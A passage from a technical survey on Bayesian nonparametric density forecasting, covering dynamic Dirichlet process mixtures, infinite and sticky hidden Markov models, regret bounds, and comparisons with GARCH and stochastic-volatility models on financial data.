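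That comparison used data from all 13 periods to estimate each density, which an online forecaster can't do. In the one real forecast, which predicted period 13 from the first 12, the point forecast differed significantly from the true density, though the posterior samples seemed to cover it. The model also needs 25,000 MCMC sweeps per fit. Rodriguez and ter Horst warn that with only one observation per period, it can hardly distinguish a single moving peak from several fixed ones.

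Mena and Ruggiero (2016), in *Dynamic density estimation with diffusive Dirichlet mixtures*, instead keep the cluster locations fixed and let the weights change. Each fraction in the stick-breaking construction follows a diffusion (a continuous random path) that stays between 0 and 1 and has a Beta(1, α) distribution at every moment. The mixing distribution is therefore always a DP, and the density changes without jumps. Like Rodriguez and ter Horst's model, this one requires MCMC.

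### A forecasting rule in continuous time

*Predictive inference with Fleming–Viot-driven dependent Dirichlet processes* (Ascolani, Lijoi and Ruggiero, 2020) gives the forecasting rule for one diffusion, in which the distribution F moves continuously but is always marginally a DP with the same α and G₀. To forecast at a later time, the rule applies the ordinary DP forecast to each subset of the past data and averages the results, weighting each subset by the probability that it is the one retained. As more time passes, more of the past data are likely to have been dropped.

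The subset shrinks one observation at a time. When m past observations remain, the waiting time until the next loss is exponential with rate m(α + m − 1)/2. With α = 1, the rate is 500,000 per unit of time at m = 1,000, 50 at m = 10 and 0.5 at m = 1, so large samples shrink much faster than small ones. After time t, a large sample has about 2/t observations left, regardless of its original size. Under a constant retention rate, by contrast, the expected fraction that survives does not depend on the size of the sample.

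The rule depends on elapsed time, so it accounts for gaps in the data, which an ordinary DP forecaster ignores. The longer the gap, the closer the forecast comes to the prior guess G₀. The correlation between two observations separated by time s is e^(−αs/2)/(α + 1), which equals the ordinary DP's value of 1/(α + 1) at s = 0 and falls to zero as s grows.

Ascolani and colleagues tested the rule on simulated counts, with 15 observations at each time. With data from five collection times, the total absolute difference between the forecast and true probabilities was about 5% for both one and two steps ahead. It was about 13% for a rival dependent DP, which was also given data from two later times. However, they chose the speed of the diffusion by comparing forecasts with the true distribution, which a real forecaster doesn't know.

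Exact calculation is also demanding, because each distinct value in the data multiplies the number of possible subsets. Most subsets have negligible probability, so Ascolani and colleagues simulate the losses 10,000 times and keep only the subsets that occur. The rule covers only data that can repeat exactly, such as counts, and the paper leaves the formulas for continuous kernels to future work.

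### Choosing the retention rate

For a forecaster whose counts fade at a constant rate, the best λ depends on how often the source changes and how complicated the density is. The sum behind the table shows that each break to a new regime costs about 1.64/(1 − λ) nats in total, which is 82 nats at λ = 0.98. The permanent cost per observation is at most about (1 − λ)(α + p/4), where p is the number of parameters estimated from fading data. If breaks are T observations apart on average, the total is smallest when

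1 − λ = √(1.64 / (T(α + p/4))).

With α = 1, one parameter and a break every 1,000 observations, the best λ is about 0.96. With 30 parameters it is about 0.99, because a complicated density needs more data to estimate. If breaks are 100 times rarer, 1 − λ should be ten times smaller.

The best λ follows a different formula when drift is gradual. If a cluster centre moves steadily by v kernel standard deviations per observation, a fading average lags behind it by v/(1 − λ). Minimising the combined loss from lag and noise gives 1 − λ = (4v²)^(1/3). If the kernel has standard deviation 1, a drift of 1.5 units in 150 observations, as in the test of the deletion urn, gives v = 0.01 and a best λ of about 0.93. The expected excess loss is 0.03 nats per observation at that λ and 0.13 at λ = 0.98.

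These formulas require the speed of change in advance. If it is unknown, the forecaster can run several rates side by side on past data and compare their cumulative log losses, or treat λ as unknown and learn it. Caron, Davy and Doucet's filter changes λ only gradually on its own, so it relies on resampling to find suitable values after a break. The 2012 work on adaptive filtering instead uses a prior that lets the forgetting factor change abruptly, so the forecaster can keep a long memory in quiet periods and discard it quickly when the source changes.

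## How can the forecast depend on the current regime or on recent values?

A forecaster that discards old data adapts quickly to a new regime but must relearn an old one when it returns. Another option is to keep all the data and determine at each step which clusters are relevant. Several extensions of the DP mixture do this, basing relevance on either the cluster that produced the latest observation or the recent values themselves.

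### One restaurant for each state

A hidden Markov model assumes that the source is always in one of several states, each with its own kernel, and that the next state depends only on the present one. The forecaster sees the observations but not the states. In the classical version, the user fixes the number of states in advance.

*The Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen, 2001) removed that limit with Dirichlet processes. Two states could never lead to the same destination if each had its own Chinese restaurant and the base distribution were continuous. In such a restaurant, the customers are past departures from the state and the tables are destinations. Each new table would draw a new cluster centre, which no other restaurant would ever draw.

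The hierarchical Dirichlet process solves the problem by making the base distribution itself a draw from a DP. Such a draw is a list of separate components with weights γ₁, γ₂, …, which sum to one. Every restaurant takes its destinations from this list, so all the states share one set of components. The rule for the next state is

P(next state is k | current state is j) = (n_jk + αγₖ) / (n_j + α),

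where n_jk counts the past moves from j to k and n_j counts all past departures from j. A move from a state to itself counts as a departure. The probability of a state not yet visited is αγ_new/(n_j + α), where γ_new is the total weight of the unvisited components.

If α is very large, every state's transition rule reduces to the shared weights γ₁, γ₂, …, so the next state no longer depends on the current one. The states are then independent draws from one set of stick-breaking weights, which is the DP mixture. With a smaller α, each state's rule starts from the shared weights and moves away from them as we observe more transitions out of that state.

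### Two regimes with counts

Suppose the source alternates between regime A, N(0, 1), and regime B, N(5, 1). The forecaster has seen 95 moves from A to A, 5 from A to B, 5 from B to A and 45 from B to B. Let α = 1, and let the shared weights be 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for all unseen regimes. The probability of staying in B is then (45 + 0.3)/51 = 0.888.

| | Next is A | Next is B | Next is new |
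|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite hidden Markov model, now in A | 0.947 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| Infinite hidden Markov model, now in B | 0.110 | 0.888 | 0.002 |
| DP mixture with the same data | 0.662 | 0.331 | 0.007 |

While the source stays in B, the Markov forecaster's log loss is lower than the DP mixture's by ln(0.888/0.331), or 1.0 nats per observation. While it stays in A, the difference is 0.36 nats. When it switches from A to B, the Markov forecaster's loss is 1.8 nats higher than the mixture's. If the source actually switches at these rates, the Markov forecaster's loss is lower by about 0.4 nats per observation on average.

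The forecaster can't observe the state, so it keeps a probability for each one. To forecast, it averages the states' rules, weighted by these probabilities. When the new value arrives, it multiplies each state's forecast probability by the density that state gave the value, then rescales. Suppose it gives A a probability of 1, and the next value is 5. The value raises B's probability from the forecast 0.05 to 0.998, so the next forecast gives B a weight of 0.89. A value of 2.5, which is equally likely under both regimes, would have left the probabilities almost unchanged.

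### The sticky version

The basic model has no preference for staying put. When it enters a state for the first time, it has no departures to learn from, so it expects to leave according to the shared weights. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A Sticky HDP-HMM with Application to Speaker Diarization*, add a constant κ to the count of moves from each state to itself:

P(next state is k | current state is j) = (n_jk + αγₖ + κ·[k = j]) / (n_j + α + κ),

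where [k = j] is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. With κ = 10 and the counts above, the probability of staying in B rises only from 0.888 to 0.907. For a state just entered, with a shared weight of 0.05, it rises from 0.05 to 0.91.

Fox and colleagues wanted to identify who was speaking when in recordings of meetings, without knowing how many people were present. Speakers return, so a method that only detects changes would not be enough. The basic model handled this badly because it split one speaker's data among several redundant states and switched rapidly between them. Once the fitting algorithm starts alternating this way, the transition counts reinforce the pattern. Fox and colleagues note that redundant states needn't matter when the aim is to average over models, as in forecasting, but that splitting the data too finely can make predictions worse.

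Stickiness, a preference for staying in the current state, also makes it possible to give each state its own DP mixture instead of a single normal curve. Without it, a regime whose density has two peaks is hard to distinguish from two regimes that alternate.

The next table returns to the earlier stream, which switches from A to B after 1,000 observations. In the last column, A returns after 1,000 observations from B. Each entry is the excess log loss over the 100 observations after the change, relative to a forecaster who is told of the change, assuming that the forecaster recognises the regime behind each value. Both concentration parameters (α and the one for the shared weights) are 1.

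| Forecaster | B appears for the first time | A returns |
|---|---|---|
| DP mixture | 336.5 | 67 |
| Fading counts, λ = 0.98 | 78 | 78 and a few more |
| Infinite hidden Markov model | 14 | 8 |
| Sticky version, κ = 10 | 10 | 8 |

Most of the Markov forecaster's loss falls on the first observation after each change. The linear blend, which restarts from the prior with probability 0.02 at each step, has about the same loss when B first appears (10.5 nats), but by the time A returns it no longer retains what it learned about A.

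Stickiness increases the loss after a single faulty reading. If one reading of 10 follows the 1,000 observations from A, the basic version assigns about a 76% probability to the next value coming from A, so its excess loss is 0.3 nats if that value is ordinary. The sticky version assigns a high probability to staying in the new state, so its excess loss is 2.9 nats. If three values near 10 arrive in a row, even the basic version assigns a probability of over 70% to a fourth, compared with 0.3% for the DP mixture.

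Both versions assume that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the source has been there, which implies that durations follow a geometric distribution. The lengths of speakers' turns in the meetings roughly did, with a mean of about 2.5 seconds. The assumption fits night and day badly, because they end on schedule. Semi-Markov models handle such cases by giving each state an explicit distribution of durations. Gradual drift also fits badly, because the model would represent it as a chain of states, each visited once, and what it learned about moves between them would never be useful again.

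### Updating the hidden Markov model online

Fox and colleagues fit the model by MCMC, with an upper limit on the number of states. Each sweep redraws the entire sequence of states with the forward–backward algorithm, which passes through the data once in each direction. With 20 possible states and 10,000 observations, a sweep takes about 4 million elementary steps, and the forecaster would have to run many sweeps after every new observation. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) still uses an upper limit and MCMC to track a speaker's emotional state from one utterance to the next.

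A particle filter is more practical online. Each particle stores its current state, the statistics of every cluster and a table of transition counts, which has 100 entries for ten states. It weights the cluster curves by the rule for its current state instead of by cluster size. With 1,000 particles and ten states, the forecaster evaluates 11,000 curves per observation, the same number as for the DP mixture, and also updates the shared weights. The transition counts are sums over each particle's history, so path degeneracy affects them too.

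### Matching the recent past

Saad and Mansinghka (2018), in *Temporally-Reweighted Chinese Restaurant Process Mixtures*, do without a transition table. Their forecaster looks at the last p values and asks which clusters followed similar values before. Each cluster stores its members together with the p values that came before each member. The weights are

cluster k: nₖ × G(last p values, given the earlier values stored with cluster k),

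new cluster: α × G(last p values, given the prior alone),

divided by their total. The matching function G is a product of p Student-t densities, one for each lag (the number of steps back), and each is fitted to the values that the cluster stored at that lag. With p = 0, this is the ordinary restaurant process.

Suppose that, with p = 1 and the counts from the two-regime example, the clusters separate the four kinds of move. When the latest value is 5, almost all the weight goes to two clusters, "0 after 5", with 5 members, and "5 after 5", with 45. Their stored values match 5 about equally well, while the other two clusters stored values near 0. With normal curves in place of Student-t ones and the prior settings of the running example, the forecast weights of "0 after 5" and "5 after 5" are about 0.09 and 0.90, close to the Markov model's 0.11 and 0.89.

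If the latest value is 10, which the forecaster has never seen, no cluster matches and the new cluster gets a weight of 0.88. The forecast returns mostly to the broad prior, whereas the DP mixture would keep 99% of its weight on A and B. This caution is useful after a jump to unfamiliar values, but the forecaster learns from the jump only once the new values have formed their own clusters.

When p, the number of lags, is large, the matching function can put far too much weight on one cluster, because it multiplies one factor per lag as if the lags were independent evidence. If each of ten lags favours one cluster by 2 to 1, the product favours it by 1,024 to 1, even when the ten values are nearly identical, as they often are in slowly changing data.

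### Forecasting the flu

Saad and Mansinghka tested the method on weekly flu rates in ten US regions, with data from January 1998 onwards. They held out the season from week 40 of 2014 to week 20 of 2015. Each week, every method forecast the next ten weeks, with flu rates available only up to two weeks earlier. The reweighted process used a ten-week window and 64 MCMC runs, each with 5,000 warm-up iterations, and drew 500 simulated futures for each forecast.

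The competing methods included a constant forecast, a straight line through the last three values, a seasonal ARIMA model (a standard linear time-series method), Facebook's Prophet software, three Gaussian processes and a hierarchical DP semi-Markov model. One version of the reweighted process used only the flu series. The other also used flu-related tweets and minimum temperatures, and gave all three series a shared cluster assignment each week.

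The flu-only version performed about as well as the Gaussian processes. The version with the extra series was the most accurate at every horizon, and its lead was clearest for the more distant weeks. Prophet and ARIMA got the peak of the season wrong, and the Gaussian processes were too uncertain after the peak, when the data contain little noise.

The extra data therefore seem to explain much of the advantage. Not all the rival models could use them. The semi-Markov model was trained without the tweets because it can't handle gaps in its training data, and the ARIMA model used only the flu series. The multi-output Gaussian process could use all the data but had no seasonal component. The test also covers only one flu season, and neighbouring regions have similar seasons. The constant and straight-line models don't produce a density, so log loss can't be used to rank all the models.

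The method suits recurring patterns, such as seasons. It also handles slow drift better than the DP mixture, because it uses the latest values to favor the clusters closest to where the series has drifted. But each cluster forecasts a fixed mean, so under steady drift the forecast always lags.

Saad and Mansinghka say that their algorithms are not optimised for streaming data. Moving one old observation to another cluster changes the matching weights at every later step, so an exact MCMC sweep takes time proportional to the square of the length of the series. Their particle algorithm takes time proportional to the length, because new observations don't change earlier weights. With 1,000 particles, ten clusters, one series and ten lags, it needs about 121,000 curve evaluations per observation, eleven times as many as the DP mixture.

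### Conditioning a joint mixture

Given the cluster assignments, the reweighted forecast is what one gets by fitting a DP mixture to stretches of p + 1 consecutive values, with no correlation inside a cluster, and conditioning on the first p. DeYoreo and Kottas (2016), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Markovian Model for Nonstationary Time Series*, use pairs of consecutive values and allow correlation. Their joint density for x_{t−1} and x_t is a mixture of two-dimensional normal curves with a DP prior on the mixing distribution. The forecast is the transition density, the conditional density of x_t given x_{t−1}:

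p(x_t | x_{t−1}) = sum over k of qₖ(x_{t−1}) × N(x_t; aₖ + bₖx_{t−1}, sₖ²),

where qₖ(x_{t−1}) is proportional to the weight of cluster k times the density that it gives to x_{t−1}. The intercept aₖ, slope bₖ and variance sₖ² follow from the cluster's means, variances and correlation. Near each cluster, the forecast is a linear regression on the latest value, and the weights blend these regressions smoothly.

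The slopes let the model follow a source that wanders. DeYoreo and Kottas simulated 500 steps of a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus standard normal noise, and the model recovered the transition densities well. The forecast was slightly off after the last value, −14.2, which was among the lowest in the series. The model can also represent steady drift easily, because a single cluster with a slope of 1 forecasts the latest value plus the average change. This is the rule that kept the excess loss constant in the earlier drift example.

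The model can't distinguish between two regimes that currently look the same. If calm and turbulent periods in share returns have the same average, a return near zero gives little information about which regime is under way. The hidden Markov model would still take into account that the previous few returns were large. More lags would help, but DeYoreo and Kottas warn that fitting the model needs more care as lags are added, particularly beyond two or three.

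### Old Faithful

Their real data are 272 waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone. After a wait of less than 60 minutes, the next wait is usually about 80 minutes. After a longer wait, the next tends to be about 55 or 80 minutes, which a forecast with one peak can't represent.

DeYoreo and Kottas compared three models by their log predictive likelihood on the last 90 waits. The threshold model uses one straight line with normal errors after a short wait and another after a long one. The restricted mixture forces each cluster to have the same mean and variance for both members of a pair, which guarantees that the series has a stationary distribution.

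| Model | Log predictive likelihood, last 90 waits | Gap to the best, nats per wait |
|---|---|---|
| Joint DP mixture | −327.4 | 0 |
| Threshold model | −344.0 | 0.18 |
| Restricted DP mixture | −364.9 | 0.42 |

Flexibility did not help in every form, since the restricted mixture did worse than the simple threshold model. These results need some caution because no model forecast the waits one by one as they arrived. DeYoreo and Kottas fitted each model once to the full series and then removed the influence of later waits by reweighting the MCMC samples. The reweighting formula is exact in principle, but it divides by a product of up to 90 densities, so a few samples can dominate the result. This tends to overstate the accuracy of models that fit the full series closely, which may favour the joint mixture.

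A true online test would have been slow. The likelihood includes the denominator of qₖ at every step, and that denominator sums over all the clusters, so the whole model has no conjugate update. Collecting 50,000 MCMC samples for the 272 waits took about 2.5 hours, longer than the geyser normally takes to erupt again, though the code had not been tuned for speed.

An approximation that needs less computation treats successive pairs of values as if they were independent two-dimensional observations. The forecaster can then update an ordinary DP mixture with a particle filter or a single-pass method and condition on the latest value to make each forecast. However, the mixture uses some of its clusters to describe x_{t−1}, which the forecaster already knows when making the forecast.

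### When the rule itself changes

All these models adapt to changes that follow a stable rule, which they learn from the whole history, and they assume the rule itself does not change. Suppose the two-regime source has made 5,000 departures from A, 5% of them to B, and the true rate then doubles to 10%. The forecaster's estimate reaches 7.5% only after another 5,000 departures.

This error adds only about 0.02 nats of loss per departure, because one or two observations are still enough to identify the regime. The loss is larger when a regime itself changes. If B's mean moves from 5 to 7 after 1,000 visits, each new value from B has an excess loss of about 2 nats under the old cluster, until the model opens another state or the old cluster's centre moves to the new mean.

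A forecaster can combine these models with forgetting, but fading every count at every step would erase a regime during a long absence. The forecaster can instead fade a state's transition counts and cluster statistics only while the source is in that state. This keeps the description of an absent regime intact and still lets the forecaster revise it gradually once the regime returns.

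## How does it compare with parametric forecasters?

A parametric forecaster fixes the shape of its density in advance and learns only a few numbers, such as a mean and a variance. It has less to learn than a DP mixture, so it should forecast slightly better if the shape is right, but more data cannot correct a wrong shape. An inequality limits how much worse the mixture can do when the shape is right, and several studies of share prices, exchange rates and interest rates measure how much better it does when the shape is wrong.

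### The most a DP mixture can lose to a single curve

The exact DP mixture averages over all partitions of the data, and one of these partitions puts every observation in the same cluster. Given that partition, the mixture is an ordinary Bayesian model with one kernel, whose prior is the base distribution. Call it the one-component model. The mixture's marginal likelihood is a sum of positive terms, one for each partition, so it is at least as large as the term for this one:

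marginal likelihood of the mixture ≥ P(one cluster) × marginal likelihood of the one-component model.

Cumulative log loss is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so

regret against the one-component model ≤ −ln P(one cluster).

*Posterior Distribution for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (2019) gives the prior probability of a partition in the form derived above from the restaurant process. For a single cluster of n members, it is α(n − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)]. With α = 1, this equals (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n, so the regret is at most ln n, which is 6.9 nats after 1,000 observations and 9.2 after 10,000.

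The argument assumes nothing about the data, which may be independent, drifting or chosen by an opponent. The bound holds after every observation. In the running example, a second observation of 0 gives the mixture a regret of 0.33 nats, below the bound of ln 2, or 0.69. If the second observation is 4 instead, the mixture is ahead by 1.96 nats, and its lead can grow without limit.

For general α, the bound is approximately α ln n − ln Γ(1 + α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The table gives exact values in nats.

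| α | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 29.8 | 41.3 |

A forecaster who learns α can get a small bound without fixing α at a small value. If α has an exponential prior with mean 1, the bound is 2.1 nats at n = 1,000 and 2.4 nats at n = 10,000, because the prior gives some weight to values of α close to zero.

The bound holds only for a one-component model with the same kernel and base distribution as the mixture. If the mixture's kernel has a fixed variance of 1, the bound does not cover a parametric model that learns its variance. The argument also gives no useful bound against a Student-t density. That density is an average of normal densities with the same mean and different variances, and a mixture of normal kernels reproduces it exactly only when every observation has its own cluster. With α = 1, this partition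 has prior probability 1/n!, so the argument gives a bound of about 5,900 nats at n = 1,000. A forecaster who expects fat tails can restore the small bound by using a Student-t kernel.

The bound also requires exact inference, because the sum must keep the term for the single-cluster partition. A particle filter loses that term when its last single-cluster particle disappears, and greedy assignment loses it when it opens a second cluster. A streaming variational method never represents the term separately. These methods may still forecast well, but the bound no longer limits their regret. Forgetting also weakens the bound, because the extra loss it causes on a stable source grows in proportion to n.

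### The cost of learning a shape

The parametric forecaster also has to learn its parameters. Clarke and Barron proved in 1990 that, for n independent observations from a smooth model with d parameters, a Bayesian forecaster's expected regret against someone who knows the parameters is (d/2) ln n plus a bounded term. The regret of the add-alpha rule with m categories is the case d = m − 1. *Communication over Individual Channels* (2012) gives the same leading term for a stricter comparison, against the best fixed distribution over a finite set of categories, chosen after seeing the data.

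A normal curve with unknown mean and variance has d = 2, so learning it adds about 6.9 nats of loss over 1,000 observations. The bound for a DP mixture with α = 1 is also about 6.9 nats. In the worst case, the mixture therefore roughly doubles the loss from learning a normal curve, but the total is still only about 0.014 nats per observation.

If a parametric forecaster assumes the wrong shape for the distribution, its excess loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, n. For data from a fat-tailed Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, even the best-fitting normal curve has an excess loss of 0.047 nats per observation, or 47 nats over 1,000 observations.

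The DP mixture has to learn such a shape gradually. Ghosal and van der Vaart proved in 2007 that, when the true density is twice differentiable and meets some further conditions, the posterior approaches it at the rate n^(−2/5), apart from a logarithmic factor. They measured error by Hellinger distance. When two densities are close, the square of this distance is usually comparable to the expected extra log loss, so the extra loss on the next observation should shrink roughly like n^(−4/5), compared with d/(2n) for a correct parametric model. The total extra loss then grows like n^(1/5) for the mixture and like ln n for the parametric model. From a thousand to a million observations, n^(1/5) quadruples while ln n doubles. If the true density is itself a mixture of normal curves with bounded widths and centres, an earlier theorem of theirs gives a rate close to 1/√n, which is nearly as fast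 as a parametric model.

These rates omit constants, so a forecaster with 500 observations cannot use them to choose a method. They also assume independent data from a fixed distribution, and economic series do not meet that assumption.

### Putting the mixture inside a volatility model

Share returns alternate between calm and turbulent periods. A plain DP mixture would forecast the same wide density in both, so economists first model the changing variance with one of two standard volatility models and then apply the mixture to what remains. GARCH computes the next variance by a fixed formula from the latest variance and the latest squared surprise. Stochastic volatility lets the log variance follow its own random path, which the forecaster has to infer. In either model, the remaining errors usually have a normal or a Student-t distribution.

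Jensen and Maheu (2010), in *Bayesian semiparametric stochastic volatility modeling*, replaced the fixed error distribution with a DP mixture. Each return is normal, with a mean set by its cluster and a variance equal to the current volatility times a factor for that cluster. The model therefore treats the rescaled errors as exchangeable, but not the returns. Fitted to 6,815 daily returns on a broad index of US shares from 1980 to 2006, it used between four and five clusters on average and gave a forecast skewed towards losses, a shape that neither a normal nor a symmetric Student-t distribution can represent.

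Jensen and Maheu's forecasting test was much smaller, covering about 650 trading days from 30 May 2006 to the end of 2008, and used no data from before January 2006. They combined the densities from four models, using the fixed weights that gave the highest total log score in hindsight, and did not report a score for each model. The full DP mixture received no weight. A restricted version, whose clusters differ in variance but share one mean, received 0.73, and stochastic volatility with Student-t errors received 0.27. Without the restricted version, the best combination's score fell from −886.4 to −889.1, a loss of 0.004 nats per day.

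Jensen and Maheu attribute the full mixture's failure to the short sample, since 755 returns provide little information about asymmetry. That is plausible and fits the theory above, because the extra flexibility hurts forecasts from the first day and helps only once there is enough data to learn the shape.

### A flexible shape or a changing one

*An Infinite Hidden Markov Model with Stochastic Volatility* (Li, Maheu and Yang, 2022) extends the DP mixture by making the cluster weights depend on the previous observation's cluster. The DP mixture is a special case of this model, so comparing the two shows how much forecasts improve when a flexible error distribution can also change over time.

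They forecast one step ahead for four series, all ending in December 2020: daily returns on Apple shares (8,823 forecasts), daily changes in the Canadian–US dollar exchange rate (10,856), daily changes in the crude oil price (7,543), and monthly growth in US industrial production (1,164). The training period was roughly the first five years of each series. The table gives log predictive likelihoods.

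| Model | Apple | Canadian dollar | Crude oil | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal errors | −20,542.5 | −3,914.8 | −16,493.0 | −1,791.8 |
| GARCH, Student-t errors | −19,953.1 | −3,636.7 | −16,226.8 | −1,649.8 |
| Stochastic volatility, normal errors | −20,037.9 | −3,688.2 | −17,019.8 | −1,662.7 |
| Stochastic volatility, Student-t errors | −19,892.6 | −3,630.0 | −16,221.8 | −1,661.1 |
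| Stochastic volatility, DP mixture | −19,893.4 | −3,616.4 | −16,213.2 | −1,641.4 |
| Infinite hidden Markov model alone | −19,934.7 | −3,716.2 | −16,231.7 | −1,635.5 |
| Stochastic volatility, infinite hidden Markov model | −19,846.9 | −3,581.0 | −16,189.9 | −1,622.7 |

The last model had the best score on all four series. The DP mixture came second on the exchange rate and on oil, and was level with the model with Student-t errors on Apple. On every daily series, the infinite hidden Markov model without a volatility component scored 19 to 100 nats worse than the DP mixture with one. For daily data, modelling smooth changes in volatility seems to matter more than modelling regimes.

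*An Infinite Hidden Markov Model with GARCH for Short-Term Interest Rates* (Li and Yang, 2025) makes a similar comparison with GARCH in place of stochastic volatility. It forecasts the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from January 1954 to December 2023, using data from 1948 onwards. The scores were 57.5 for GARCH with normal errors, 188.0 with Student-t errors, 188.1 with a DP mixture and 233.7 with an infinite hidden Markov model. The scores are positive because monthly rate changes are usually small fractions of a point, so the densities often exceed one.

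The next table puts the five series together and shows the gain in nats from each step, with the volatility model held fixed.

| Series | Normal to Student-t errors | Student-t to DP mixture | DP mixture to infinite hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 145.3 | −0.8 | 46.5 |
| Canadian dollar | 58.2 | 13.6 | 35.3 |
| Crude oil | 798.0 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Industrial production | 1.6 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
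| Treasury bill rate | 130.4 | 0.2 | 45.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from modeling fat tails, which takes only one extra parameter. Replacing Student-t errors with a DP mixture gained 41 nats in total over 29,226 forecasts, and letting the mixture change over time gained another 169. Li and Yang conclude that the DP mixture captures the fat tails in interest rates but misses important changes in the distribution.

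Industrial production is the only one of the five series in which the fixed mixture improved the forecast by more than about 0.001 nats per observation. The DP mixture gained 19.7 nats there, or 0.017 per month, while Student-t errors hardly helped, perhaps because the volatility model already produced the fat tails. The very large figure for oil is at least partly due to a few extreme days. The series contains one daily fall of 41% and one rise of 64%, measured as log changes, and normal errors give such moves almost no density.

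Li and colleagues note that the changing mixture's lead over the DP mixture built up slowly on oil and industrial production, probably because a table of transition probabilities takes more data to estimate than one list of weights. On Treasury bills, the DP mixture and Student-t errors kept pace with the changing mixture until about 1980 and then fell behind.

The scores also depended on the prior for how fast volatility changes. Li and colleagues tried three. Their own model ranked first under all of them, but on the exchange rate its score fell by 56 nats between the tightest and the loosest, more than its 35-nat lead over the DP mixture. Under the loosest prior, Student-t errors beat the DP mixture on that series by 10.6 nats, so the ranking of those two depends on the volatility prior, which is unrelated to the shape of the errors.

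### Learning where new clusters belong

*An Infinite Hidden Markov Model for Short-term Interest Rates* (Maheu and Yang, 2015) studies the same interest rate at weekly intervals and suggests that the choice of base distribution can matter more than the number of clusters. It models the weekly change as normal, with a mean that depends on the latest rate and a variance proportional to that rate. The coefficients and the scale of the variance depend on a hidden state. The paper compares the infinite version with models of two or three states, fitting each both with a fixed prior for the parameters of every state and with a prior learned from the states already seen, so that the parameters of a new state come from a realistic range.

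The log predictive likelihoods below cover 3,043 weeks, from December 1955 to March 2014.

| Model | Fixed prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2,422.8 | 2,631.2 |
| Three states | 2,435.4 | 2,805.2 |
| Infinite | 2,432.6 | 2,860.1 |

With the fixed prior, the infinite model did slightly worse than the three-state model. Learning the prior raised the infinite model's score by 427 nats, putting it 55 nats ahead of the three-state model. A vague base distribution G₀ in a DP mixture spreads the forecast for a new cluster too thinly, and the fixed prior probably has the same drawback.

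GARCH with normal errors scored 2,118.0. Student-t errors raised GARCH's score on the monthly rates by 130 nats, so the normal distribution's thin tails probably explain part of its 742-nat deficit here. The infinite model also beat the three-state model in the later period, from January 2000, by 1,333.4 to 1,306.2. Changing the priors lowered the infinite model's score for that period by at most 9 nats.

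### Point forecasts and extreme losses

Models with better density forecasts did not have much better point forecasts. For Apple, the exchange rate and oil, the root mean squared errors of the models in the table above differ by less than 0.4%. On industrial production, the model with the best density forecasts had the largest point error of the 14 models in Li and colleagues' comparison, 1.606 against 1.575 for the best. Maheu and Yang found that point forecasts improved by about half a percent over the three-state model. On monthly rates, the infinite hidden Markov model without GARCH had the best point forecasts, although adding GARCH raised its density score by 34 nats.

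This is reasonable for series whose average is hard to predict, because a model can predict when the next change is likely to be large without predicting its direction. A forecaster who needs only the mean gains little from a DP mixture in these data.

Risk managers care more about the lower tail. Li and colleagues jointly scored two measures of it, the value-at-risk (the loss exceeded with a probability of 1% or 5%) and the expected shortfall (the average loss beyond that point). Their own model was best at the 5% level on all four series. The fixed DP mixture scored worse than GARCH with Student-t errors in seven of eight comparisons, although its log predictive likelihood was higher on every series. Its advantage under log loss must therefore come mostly from other parts of the density, so it helps to score the tail separately when decisions depend on rare losses.

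### Portfolios

In *Beyond Conditional Second Moments*, Li and Maheu (2025) asked whether better density forecasts are worth money to an investor. They modelled the joint monthly returns of five assets with a multivariate GARCH model, combined with normal errors, a DP mixture or an infinite hidden Markov model. They forecast five US industry portfolios from 1991 to 2020 and, separately, five factor portfolios, which represent characteristics such as company size, from 1999 to 2023.

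| Model | Industry portfolios | Factor portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal errors | −4,523.4 | −3,561.3 |
| Asymmetric GARCH, normal errors | −4,521.5 | −3,556.8 |
| GARCH, DP mixture | −4,492.1 | −3,538.2 |
| GARCH, infinite hidden Markov model | −4,478.6 | −3,523.9 |

The asymmetric version lets a loss raise future volatility more than a gain of the same size does. The DP mixture beat it by 29 nats on the industries and 19 on the factors, and these gains were larger than those the changing mixture then added. But the comparison includes no model with Student-t errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simple fat-tailed distribution would have captured.

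Each month, a simulated investor chose the portfolio with the highest expected utility under a model's forecast. Li and Maheu computed the annual fee, as a percentage of wealth, that would make the investor indifferent between two models after the fact. The table gives the fee for switching to the infinite hidden Markov version, for an investor with low risk aversion, no trading costs and no short selling. A negative fee means the other model did better.

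| Switching from | Industries, borrowing allowed | Industries, no borrowing | Factors, borrowing allowed | Factors, no borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, DP mixture | 1.58% | 0.12% | 1.51% | 0.18% |
| Asymmetric GARCH, normal errors | 2.56% | 0.30% | 2.72% | 0.28% |
| Equal weights | 5.55% | −0.26% | 7.95% | 1.31% |
| Weights by market value | 5.30% | −0.50% | 4.85% | −1.63% |

The first two rows imply that the DP mixture was worth about one percentage point a year more than GARCH with normal errors if the investor could borrow, and 0.1 to 0.2 points more if not. Nearly all the value came from deciding when to borrow. Without borrowing, weighting the factor portfolios by market value beat the best statistical model in eight of the nine combinations of risk aversion and trading cost.

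Trading costs also reversed the results under a simpler measure, the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. With no costs, the infinite hidden Markov version usually had the highest ratio. At a cost of 1% of the amount traded, every model-based portfolio had a negative ratio, while the equally weighted portfolio's stayed positive. The Sharpe ratio is not quite a fair test of the model-based portfolios, because they were chosen to maximise utility. Even so, trading costs can easily cancel the gain from trading on small monthly changes in a density forecast.

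### Refitting and independence

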